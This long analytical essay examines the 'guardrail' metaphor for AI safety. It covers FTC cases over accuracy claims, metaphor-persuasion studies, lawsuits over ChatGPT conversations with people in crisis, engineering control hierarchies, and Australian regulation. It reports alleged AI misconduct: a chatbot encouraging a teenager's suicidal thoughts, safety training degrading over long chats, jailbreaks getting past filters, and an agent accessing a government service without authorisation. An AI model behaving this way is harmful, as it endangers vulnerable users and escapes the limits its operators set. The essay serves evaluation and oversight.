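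Evolv also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The terms are in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December. Evolv now needs evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days did not get this option, presumably because they had already seen how well the scanners worked.

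### A number, an adjective and a product name

American law allows puffery, which is boasting so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would rely on it. A vendor can call its product "the most delightful chatbot in banking" because no test could prove that wrong, but "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" is a factual claim, and the vendor needs evidence for it.

A claim can be factual without containing a number. "Detects all weapons," for example, is false if the scanner misses a knife. In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates and no racial or gender bias. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, the FTC accused the company of having no evidence for its accuracy claim. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its product "hallucination-free"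 needs evidence, just as it would for a percentage.

"Safe" is harder to classify. NVIDIA advertises guardrails that keep applications "safe", and it could argue that business customers take this as a general aim. The word is more specific in a phrase such as "safe for children under 13", or next to a test result. The FTC considers the overall impression an advert gives, so a vendor can't rely on a caveat deep in its technical documentation to correct a misleading headline.

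A product's name can imply a claim about what the product does. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, Evolv insisted on calling its product a "weapons detection" system and not a "metal detector", which the FTC dismissed as "solely a marketing distinction". Evolv's order covers claims it makes by implication, "including through the use of a product name, endorsement, depiction, or illustration". A case against the word "guardrails" alone would probably be weak, because it describes a function much less directly than "weapons detection" does. A vendor could also defend it as the ordinary name for a type of software, and one that promises guardrails and delivers a filter has arguably kept its promise. The case would be stronger against an advert that showed a car bouncing safely off a barrier above the words "nothing gets through".

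### Evidence for a blocking rate

The FTC's order binds only Workado, but the records it requires Workado to keep are a good guide to what the FTC would want to see from a vendor that tells the bank its filter "blocks 95% of harmful messages".

| Records Workado must keep | The equivalent for a message filter |
|---|---|
| The test protocol and the reasons for the chosen measures | Who decided which messages were harmful, and whether 95% is recall or accuracy |
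| The test data, their sources and the mix of classes | The messages themselves, and how many were harmful |
| Steps to keep training and test data apart | Evidence that the filter hadn't learned from the same attacks |
| Reasons why the data suit the expected use | Why the messages resemble those of a bank's customers and attackers |
| Statistical analysis, including confusion matrices | Counts of harmful messages blocked and missed, and of harmless ones blocked and passed |

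A confusion matrix is the table of those four counts. The bank can use it to calculate the miss rate and the false-positive rate, and then estimate how the filter would perform on the bank's own mix of messages. A vendor that advertises only the blocking rate might mislead the bank by omission if the filter also blocks a third of harmless messages.

Many vendors build products on other companies' guard models, much as Workado built its product on the students' detector. A vendor that takes Llama Guard, writes new categories for it and sells it to banks can't simply reuse Meta's test results, because both the rules and the messages have changed. It would have to test its own product at the settings its customers use. A vendor that advertises a maximum, as Amazon does with "up to 88%", should also be able to state the conditions under which customers reach that figure.

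The order also requires Workado's evidence to be timely. A filter vendor that repeats last year's figure after a new kind of jailbreak has spread may no longer have adequate evidence for it. Workado must also keep tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. A guardrail vendor under a similar order couldn't discard a bank's email reporting that the filter misses fraud attempts in Spanish.

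### No action against a guardrail vendor so far

As of early October 2026, neither the FTC nor any state attorney general appears to have announced an action over the advertised performance of a language-model guardrail. On 30 September, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios described the inquiry as being about AI safety, and there is no public evidence that it concerns advertising.

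The settlements don't show how a court would rule, because no judge decided whether the allegations were true. But the FTC's approach has survived a change of leadership. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, backed the action against Evolv as an ordinary commissioner, and he chaired the FTC when it acted against Workado. It also doesn't matter that guardrail vendors sell mainly to organisations, since Evolv's customers were schools and Pieces' were hospitals.

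Without waiting for a regulator, the bank can ask the vendor for the confusion matrix and a description of the test data before it signs. It can also have the contract state the advertised rate and the conditions under which that rate applies.

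## What buyers and users expect from guardrails

Critics of the metaphor worry that the word "guardrail" leads some banks to expect something solid, so they don't ask their vendors for a confusion matrix. A bank that does ask has already stopped relying on the word. Experiments can test whether a word has this influence. The best-known experiments on metaphor and judgement are about crime, and psychologists disagree about what they found.

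### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

The researchers had first asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If readers apply the same ideas to crime, they should favour police and prisons after reading the beast version, and dealing with causes such as poverty and poor schools after reading the virus version.

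As predicted, 74% of the students who read about a beast mainly suggested enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Four more experiments, with paid participants recruited online, varied how the metaphor appeared.

| How participants met the metaphor | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the report | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
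| In a separate word task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

In the last two rows, participants chose an issue to look into instead of proposing a solution, and the percentages show how many chose the police or the prisons.

Two of these results would matter to software buyers if they also held for guardrails. First, the metaphor had an effect when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that readers fit later facts into a picture they already have. Buyers usually see a product's name before its documentation, so the name could affect how they read the rest. Second, participants rarely noticed the metaphor's influence. When the students had to underline the part of the report that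 influenced them most, only 15 chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. A buyer who says the word "guardrail" made no difference to her could therefore be wrong.

### A failed repeat and a reply

In 2013 the same two psychologists published a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which readers chose from a list of policies. They again found an effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) thought the design left room for other explanations. Comparing two metaphors can't show which one influenced people, so they added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". The rest of the report was also full of metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", so they wrote a plainer text for some readers. In two of their four experiments, they asked about policies both before and after reading.

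They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. They scored each person from 0, for choosing two reform policies, to 2, for choosing two enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. Reading about crime did shift people toward enforcement, whichever version they read. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the reading to 1.15 after it.

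Steen and colleagues ran the fourth experiment because the first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to rule out a small effect. They calculated that each had less than a 30% chance of detecting one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement was due to one of the five policies on the list, neighbourhood watch schemes. Steen and colleagues had followed the original studies and counted these schemes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated them at 59 in the earlier research, but a new group rated them at 37 in 2014.

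The reply combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the effect was reversed. A result that changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile, even if they have a good reason to reclassify it. On the raw counts, a gap of 4.4 points would arise by chance about one time in six if the metaphor had no effect. But the published analysis found a significant effect after adjusting for readers' politics, age and sex.

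Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran an experiment without the disputed policy. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who had read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who had read about it as a virus. They call the result significant because more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 if the groups were about equal in size.

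In 2011 they reported that the metaphor made more difference than whether somebody was a Republican or a Democrat. In the 2015 experiment, the metaphor made a difference of 7.6 points, while party made a difference of 22. The effect may be real, but if so it is probably much smaller than the first results suggested.

### From Addison to a software purchase

None of these experiments used the word "guardrail" or described an AI product, so they don't show that the word misleads anybody. Their conditions also differed from those of a software purchase. Participants read one paragraph about a fictional city and answered within minutes. A bank's staff, who will have to answer for the result, may spend months on a purchase, read the documentation and try the product. These steps give them chances to correct a first impression, although some buyers skip most of them.

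Familiarity may also weaken the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention a theory that people process a metaphor as a comparison when it is new to them. An engineer who has installed guardrails for three years may hear the word and think of the filter she configured last week, not a road. If so, the metaphor is more likely to affect a director who approves the budget or a customer who sees the word in an advert than it is to affect her.

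A direct test of how the word "guardrail" affects buyers would be fairly simple. Researchers could give software buyers the same product description, including error rates, but call the product a "guardrail" for half of them and a "control" for the rest. They could then ask each buyer how many harmful messages in 100 the product would stop, and whether they would pay for a trial or assign someone to read the logs. The questions about trials and logs matter more, because a wrong guess does little harm if the buyer then tests the product.

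Researchers would need to choose the comparison word carefully. According to the 2015 reply, "problem" isn't simply "beast" with the metaphor removed, since it also makes crime sound less severe. "Filter" and "firewall" evoke their own images, and even "control" may make a classifier sound stronger than it is. Researchers would also need about 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.6 points, and procurement staff are harder to recruit than online volunteers.

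A survey of what buyers expect from guardrails would have to name the protections separately and ask when anyone last tested them. Asking companies only whether they "have guardrails" would not be enough, because the word covers so many different measures. The survey would also need to include both the people who run the system and those who bought it, because their answers may differ.

### The debate at dxw

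In June 2026, staff at dxw, a consultancy that builds systems for clients, argued on Slack about whether "guardrails" is a useful metaphor or gives clients a false sense of security. The firm published both sides in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*

Those who wanted to drop the word "guardrail" said that a barrier on a motorway or a cliff edge is fairly predictable, and that when it fails, people can usually see the damage and work out what went wrong. An AI guardrail may be only a sternly worded instruction in a prompt, or a second AI that checks the first. They thought this amounted to "asking the AI to behave", while users believe that the forbidden thing can't happen. They warned that an AI could, for example, delete the live database a business runs on. They would rather discuss AI with clients as they already discuss other security problems, in terms of the likely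 threats, how much risk the client will accept, and what each protection costs.

The word's defenders replied that physical guardrails aren't perfectly safe either. People can climb over a balcony rail, and corrosion can weaken a motorway barrier without anyone telling drivers. They added that the word is now so common that campaigning against it might be a waste of effort.

The road image suggests six things about a guardrail, including that its strength is known and its failure is visible. These two are true of a new barrier that somebody inspects, but less true of an old one that nobody checks for corrosion. A road agency knows that steel rusts and where to look for it, while a company that has just bought a language-model filter may not know what to inspect.

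The critics' argument is strongest against instructions and AI checkers. It doesn't apply to fixed code such as the bank's address check, which enforces a hard stop. A client who hears "guardrails" can't tell which kind they are being offered, and that seems a stronger objection to the word than any flaw in the metaphor.

The two sides agreed that being open about the risks matters more than the name. dxw ends by promising to put the right controls in place, and warns that, "like physical guardrails, they aren't impenetrable". Keeping the comparison and adding a caveat is sensible for a consultancy, whose staff can explain the caveat to each client in person. It works less well on a product page, where the slogan may be in large type and the caveat in a separate document, as with some of NVIDIA's and Amazon's claims.

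The debate is weak evidence about clients, because no client takes part and it records only what one supplier's staff think their clients may believe. It does show that people in the trade take the risk of a false sense of security seriously.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

Members of the public who use ChatGPT are unlikely to ask for test results, and some turn to it in distress. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. Their claims are for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

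On the day of the filing, OpenAI described its protections in a post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Since early 2023, it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support. Classifiers blocked answers that went against this training, with stricter settings for minors, and the model directed people to crisis lines. ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions. Human reviewers looked at conversations where someone seemed to be planning to hurt others. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

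In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses. The first was that the safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a person first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The second was that the classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they had rated it as less serious than it was.

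Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that ChatGPT's "safety guardrails" may degrade, although the spokesperson it quoted spoke of "safeguards" and "safety training". OpenAI was describing a change in how the model itself behaves, separate from a fault in the filter. A reader who takes "guardrails" in the narrow sense would instead picture the outer filter degrading.

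The admission is hard to fit to the idea of a fixed strength. A driver who has been on the road for six hours meets the same barrier as one who has just set off. ChatGPT's protection, by OpenAI's account, depends partly on what has already happened in the conversation. "Degrade" could suggest wear, but a model's parameters don't change during a chat. What changes is the text the model works from, which includes the earlier messages. After several hundred of them, that text may look quite unlike the exchanges on which the developer trained and tested the model. (OpenAI doesn't give a cause in the post, so this is only a likely explanation.)

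Length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one sensitive message in 1,000, and each answer is independent of the others. Over 300 sensitive messages, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the failure rate rises as the conversation goes on, the chance is higher still. A test of single messages would measure the one-in-1,000 rate and miss the rise. The people who most need the protection may also talk to the chatbot longest.

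The failure was also hard to see, unlike a dent in a physical barrier. The user may be in no state to notice it, and a parent in the next room can't see it. OpenAI can search for such cases because it runs the service, but it has to know what to look for. It wrote that it had learned about the problem with long conversations "over time".

### Misuse as a defence

In its response to the Raines' suit, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company's terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account. The family's lawyer,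 Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The court will decide whether misuse is a valid legal defence, but that defence is hard to reconcile with what people expect of a guardrail. A road agency puts up a barrier for drivers who break the rules as well as for those who follow them. OpenAI also assumed, in designing its safeguards for people who mention suicide, that some users would raise the subject whatever the terms say. A parent who had heard of these safeguards would hardly expect them to protect a child in crisis only if the child had complied with the terms of service.

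The case is still in progress. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on 4 August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, a preparatory step that does not decide any of the allegations.

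### What OpenAI changed

A week after its August post, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls within a month and send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI expected these models to handle distress better, whereas Anthropic's fallback is to a weaker model.

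OpenAI later published test results for an updated version of GPT-5, the model that had become ChatGPT's default in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI called the model over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The first result is an improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but 9 of every 100 suicide-related responses in the test still fell short. Publishing a figure for long conversations is useful, but the 95% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each answer or to whole conversations. The claim is much stronger if it applies to whole conversations, because a 5% failure rate per answer would give a long conversation many chances to go wrong.

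OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) announced further updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually from small cues. A filter that reads one message at a time can't do this, because each message may look harmless on its own.

Two newer lawsuits allege failures after the first changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also describe three months of conversations about philosophy that gradually turned towards suicide. If their account is accurate, this is the slow-building risk that OpenAI's May 2026 update was meant to catch.

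The other suit concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision and later drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, for her to stop her medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports that she was using GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that newer models were better at spotting cases that need urgent care, which may well be true but didn't help somebody still using GPT-4o.

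### The states' lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about products that were in fact harmful. Florida had brought a similar case in June. Oregon sued for $2 billion on 17 November, accusing OpenAI of lying to parents about how safe ChatGPT is, according to *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026).

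The October suits are more directly about language-model guardrails than the actions against Workado, Pieces and Evolv. Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to bypass. But the main charge concerns safety in general, which is harder to test than a blocking rate.

The states treat more than advertising as a signal of safety. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the complaints, OpenAI's façade of safety included its non-profit status, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and an age rating of 12+ or 13+ for its app. The age rating is probably the one most parents saw. It is short and familiar from films and games, but parents can't learn from it how the chatbot behaves after 200 messages.

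The states' suits are weak evidence of how the word "guardrail" affects expectations, because their allegations don't establish what parents believed. Under consumer law, the states may not need to prove that. The evidence could improve if the courts hear from parents about what they read, what they took it to mean, and whether they supervised their children less as a result.

### Questions for a vendor

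A buyer doesn't have to wait for that. The bank can find out what a vendor means by "guardrails" by asking a few questions. The replies below are invented.

| The bank's question | A reply that settles little | A reply the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer does the work? | "The chatbot has robust guardrails" | "The model has refusal training, and a classifier reads each answer before the customer does" |
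| What did you test it on? | "Leading benchmarks" | "4,000 chats with bank customers, 500 of them over 100 messages long, using the version you are buying" |
| What does it miss? | "It blocks up to 95%" | "It missed 14% of harmful answers in short chats and 26% in long ones" |
| What does it block by mistake? | "Very little" | "It blocked 90 of 20,000 harmless answers" |
| Who maintains it? | "We improve it continuously" | "We repeat these tests before every change and send you the results" |

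The vendor's reply about what the classifier misses may look worse than "up to 95%", but the bank can plan around it. If the classifier is weaker in long chats, the bank can end a chat after a set number of messages or pass the customer to staff. It can't make that decision if the vendor has tested only single messages.

The version matters because vendors change their products without the buyer doing anything. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It then stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, and Thubron reports that it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. Each change may have been sensible, but earlier test results describe the product as it was before the change.

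The vendor can retrain a classifier, but the bank also has maintenance to do, because it receives the complaints and knows when its fees or rules change. Somebody at the bank should read a random sample of chats, including ones that no filter flagged, since those include the problems the filters missed. If they read 200 and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so they will need to keep reading.

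## Two proposals for a better picture: layers of protection and leashes

Many buyers start from a product's name, so a better metaphor might lead them to ask better questions, though buyers who already know what to ask can learn about a product whatever it is called. Safety researchers at the University of York suggest thinking of AI safety as a set of ranked and layered controls, as engineers already do in other industries. Two American academics suggest a leash, but they have lawmakers in mind rather than software vendors.

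### York's three objections

On 20 December 2024, the University of York announced *AI Guardrails: Concepts, Models and Methods*, a white paper by John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. The announcement, *New white paper* (2024), asks whether guardrails are "an over-simplistic view" of how to control AI's risks, and includes a photograph of a safety barrier on a sharp bend.

McDermid and colleagues object that neither the users nor the operator of a language model can see where in its vast space of possible behaviour a guardrail begins to act. A driver, by contrast, can see both the road and the rail. If the bank's chatbot refuses to answer a question about fraud, the customer can't tell whether rewording it would work. The bank can find out only by trying many wordings.

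They also point out that nobody knows where safe capability ends. Road engineers know where the cliff is before they put up a barrier, but an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release. Anthropic's wide safety margin around biology at Fable 5's launch was partly a response to this uncertainty. The objection is weaker for a narrow product. The bank can forbid its chatbot from ever sending a card to an unverified address without knowing where dangerous capability begins in general.

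Their remaining objection is that guardrails protect only people who use them properly. A stair rail helps people who hold it, and a roadside barrier is meant to stop a car that drifts off course, not a person who deliberately climbs over it, as a jailbreaker does. A company can also misuse a guardrail accidentally, for example by filtering customers' messages but forgetting to filter the chatbot's answers.

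### The drone and the sepsis patient

The York paper distinguishes intrinsic controls, which are part of the AI, from extrinsic controls, which act on it from outside. Refusal training is intrinsic, and a separate classifier is extrinsic. Two of the paper's examples, a drone that must not stall and an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, help explain when an outer barrier is enough.

A fixed-wing drone stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, which can happen if it flies too slowly. Engineers can work out the limits for each design, and sensors can measure speed and angle many times a second. A small separate program can therefore act much as the word "guardrail" suggests, by overriding the AI's command before the drone reaches those limits. The program works regardless of why the AI gave the command, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they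 could test the AI.

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The harm from a bad dose may show only when it is too late to reverse, so a monitor that responds only after the patient gets worse is no use. A fixed maximum dose would help a little, but a limit high enough for the sickest patients would still allow an overdose for others. The developer therefore has to make the AI that recommends doses less likely to suggest a harmful one, for instance by penalising large, sudden changes of dose during training.

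Chatbots have both kinds of problem. The bank's address rule is like the drone, because a program can check the address before the bank sends the card. The risk that builds slowly in some ChatGPT conversations is more like sepsis, and much depends on how the model answers long before an outer filter has anything to block.

### Five levels of control

The York paper also sets out a five-level hierarchy of controls. Safety engineers use such rankings to decide what to try first, and they generally prefer removing a danger to relying on people to be careful around it. The table shows the version common in workplace safety, applied to the bank.

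| Level | In a factory that uses a toxic solvent | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the solvent | Give the chatbot no access to the card system |
| Substitution | Switch to a less toxic solvent | Answer questions about fees with prewritten text |
| Engineering controls | Install fans that remove the fumes | Have fixed code check addresses and a classifier check answers |
| Administrative controls | Limit the hours each worker spends near the solvent | Have staff read a sample of chats every week |
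| Personal protective equipment | Give the workers masks | Tell customers to check any fee against the official price list |

Most products sold as guardrails belong on the middle level. A safety engineer would first ask whether the bank's chatbot needs access to the card system at all and whether something simpler could do the job. A bank that starts by comparing filters skips both questions, and a filter vendor has little reason to raise them.

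The levels also help to sort measures that look alike. An instruction in a system prompt is part of the software, but it works more like a sign on a factory wall than an engineering control because, as critics at dxw pointed out, the model may fail to follow it. Fable 5's fallback to an older model is a form of substitution. Refusal training is harder to place because it reduces the danger at its source, which engineers like, but a jailbreak can bring the danger back.

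The hierarchy fits general-purpose models less well than factories. A paint maker may be able to change its solvent and sell much the same paint, but a developer who removes a model's ability to find software flaws takes that ability away from defenders as well as attackers. Applying the top two levels can therefore make a general-purpose model much less useful, though it may barely affect a bank chatbot with a few set tasks.

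### When layers fail together

Companies usually combine controls at several levels, hoping that each catches what the others miss. The metaphor of layers is more accurate than that of a single rail because it implies that every layer has gaps. But people may count the layers without checking whether the gaps coincide. This problem, called common-mode failure, can occur when two of the layers are related language models.

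Controls from different levels are less likely to fail together, but they still can. Suppose the bank adds a classifier for suspicious requests alongside its address check. The address check should still stop a thief who fools the classifier. But if the chatbot can also update the customer's verified address, the thief can ask it to change the address first and then ask for the card. The code then works as its programmer intended and sends the card to the thief, although a diagram of the system would still show two layers.

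People can link layers in a similar way. An employee who knows that a classifier has already passed a chat may read it less carefully, and the classifier's developer may tolerate more misses because staff will read the chats. To find such dependencies, the bank has to attack the whole system at once and count the attacks that get through every layer.

### Why York keeps the word

McDermid and colleagues object to the word "guardrail" but advise engineers to keep using it. This makes good practical sense because the word is already common in discussions of AI risk, as the University of York acknowledges, and engineers may have little influence on those discussions if they refuse to use it. They can accept the word and then ask which control the speaker means, whether it is inside or outside the model, and what happens when it fails.

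Like dxw's caveat, though, a careful definition helps only people who have somebody to explain it to them.

### A leash for companies

When American politicians call for "guardrails" on AI, they usually mean laws. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, published in the journal Risk Analysis in May 2025, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum object to this use of the word. Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Crum was then a doctoral student in computer science at Notre Dame, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). Coglianese and Crum criticize regulation by fixed rules. They do not object to software filters, and they expect companies would install some guardrails of their own.

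Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules, which work well when a regulator knows in advance what companies should do. AI systems recommend films, look for tumours, steer cars and write text, and each can go wrong in its own ways. Developers keep changing their systems and know more about them than any regulator does. As a result, a rule that suits one system today may be useless for another, or for the same system next year.

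They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might even make matters worse if it stopped developers from using data on race to find the discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to manage its own risks, an approach known as management-based regulation. A company has to identify how its system could cause harm, write procedures to prevent it, test them, keep records and revise the plan as it learns more. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the work. Under such a law, the bank would have to find out what its chatbot could do to customers, decide what to do about it, and show an auditor that it had followed its own plan. The law would not require the bank's filter to block a set share of harmful messages, such as 95%.

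The leash stands for this arrangement because it gives a dog room to explore, but somebody has to hold the other end. By contrast, Coglianese and Crum say that roadside guardrails, once in place, protect people "without any further human involvement." McDermid and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that guardrails protect only those who use them properly. The two readings concern different people, since a barrier needs no attendant to protect a driver who drifts off the road, but it isn't designed for someone who sets out to defeat it. Because the guardrail metaphor supports both readings, it is a poor guide to who has to do what.

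The leash metaphor has a clear advantage over the guardrail metaphor because a dog, unlike a car, has a character. Coglianese and Crum compare a company with harmful aims to an owner who trains a dog to bite. A well-meaning company may also train its system badly, or the system may not follow its makers' instructions, like a dog that ignores its handler. None of these cases fits easily with the image of a neutral car beside a barrier. How firmly the leash must be held also depends on the setting, since a German shepherd needs more restraint in a playground than in the wilderness.

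Coglianese and Crum cite studies that link management-based rules to less toxic air pollution and fewer illnesses from food. Researchers can measure emissions and count people who fall ill, but nobody has a comparable count of customers whom chatbots have misled, so a bad plan could stay in place much longer. Coglianese and Crum also want audits because companies may only "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing.

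They don't propose to abolish fixed rules. A law might require every chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm, because the risk and the response are both clear. The EU's AI Act already mixes the two approaches. It bans some uses outright, and for high-risk systems it requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process".

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's government used "guardrails" to mean something very close to a leash. In September 2024, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) quotes the responsible minister, Ed Husic, as saying people wanted protections "if things go off the rails".

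All ten guardrails are duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI:

- publish a process that makes clear who is accountable
- identify and reduce risks
- protect systems and manage the quality and origin of data
- test models and monitor them in use
- make meaningful human oversight possible
- tell people when they are dealing with AI
- let people challenge decisions that affect them
- share information with other companies in the supply chain
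- keep records that outsiders can check
- assess and certify compliance with the guardrails

None of these requires a company to install a filter. The last two exist mainly to show that the company has followed the others, a function roadside guardrails don't have. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also wrote that mandatory guardrails "must be flexible and adaptable" and "are not static", as Coglianese and Crum say of leashes. An Australian who heard only that the government planned "mandatory AI guardrails" could easily have expected limits on what chatbots may say.

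The government considered three ways of making the duties law: changing existing rules sector by sector, passing a framework law, or passing a single AI Act. It has done none of these for the ten guardrails. On 2 December 2025 it released a National AI Plan, which confirmed that the guardrails would not go ahead. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this a "major reversal". *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) said both that the government had "dumped" the guardrails and that it was "pausing" work on them. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), leaves them out and relies instead on existing laws, a new AI Safety Institute and voluntary guidance.

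Within a year, Australia had turned back towards binding rules. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). On 10 November the government said it would require companies that build the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce this. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan as a response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics service without authorisation.

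Some of the 2024 duties have therefore returned under the name "Australian AI Standards", but for fewer companies. The original proposal covered deployers as well as developers, so it could have applied to a bank that used AI in a high-risk setting. The November plan covers frontier developers. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, including giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI laboratories. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explained on 2 December that the recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

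On 25 November, Parliament passed a related law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* reports maximum penalties of 5% of a company's global revenue. The Act is again more like a leash than a rail, because it puts a general duty on companies and leaves much of the method to them.

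### Who holds the leash

One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the street at night. The car's AI detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her or predict whether their paths would meet. The leash in this case was oversight by a human driver, who sat in the car to take over if the system failed but was allegedly watching television on her phone.

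Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That is a fair reply, because they want the whole company to hold the leash, not only the person in the driver's seat. It also means that "oversight" covers very different jobs. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that legal requirements for "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into regulation. An employee who reads yesterday's chats can find a problem, but too late to prevent the harm it has already done. An employee who can switch the chatbot off has control only if she learns of the problem in time.

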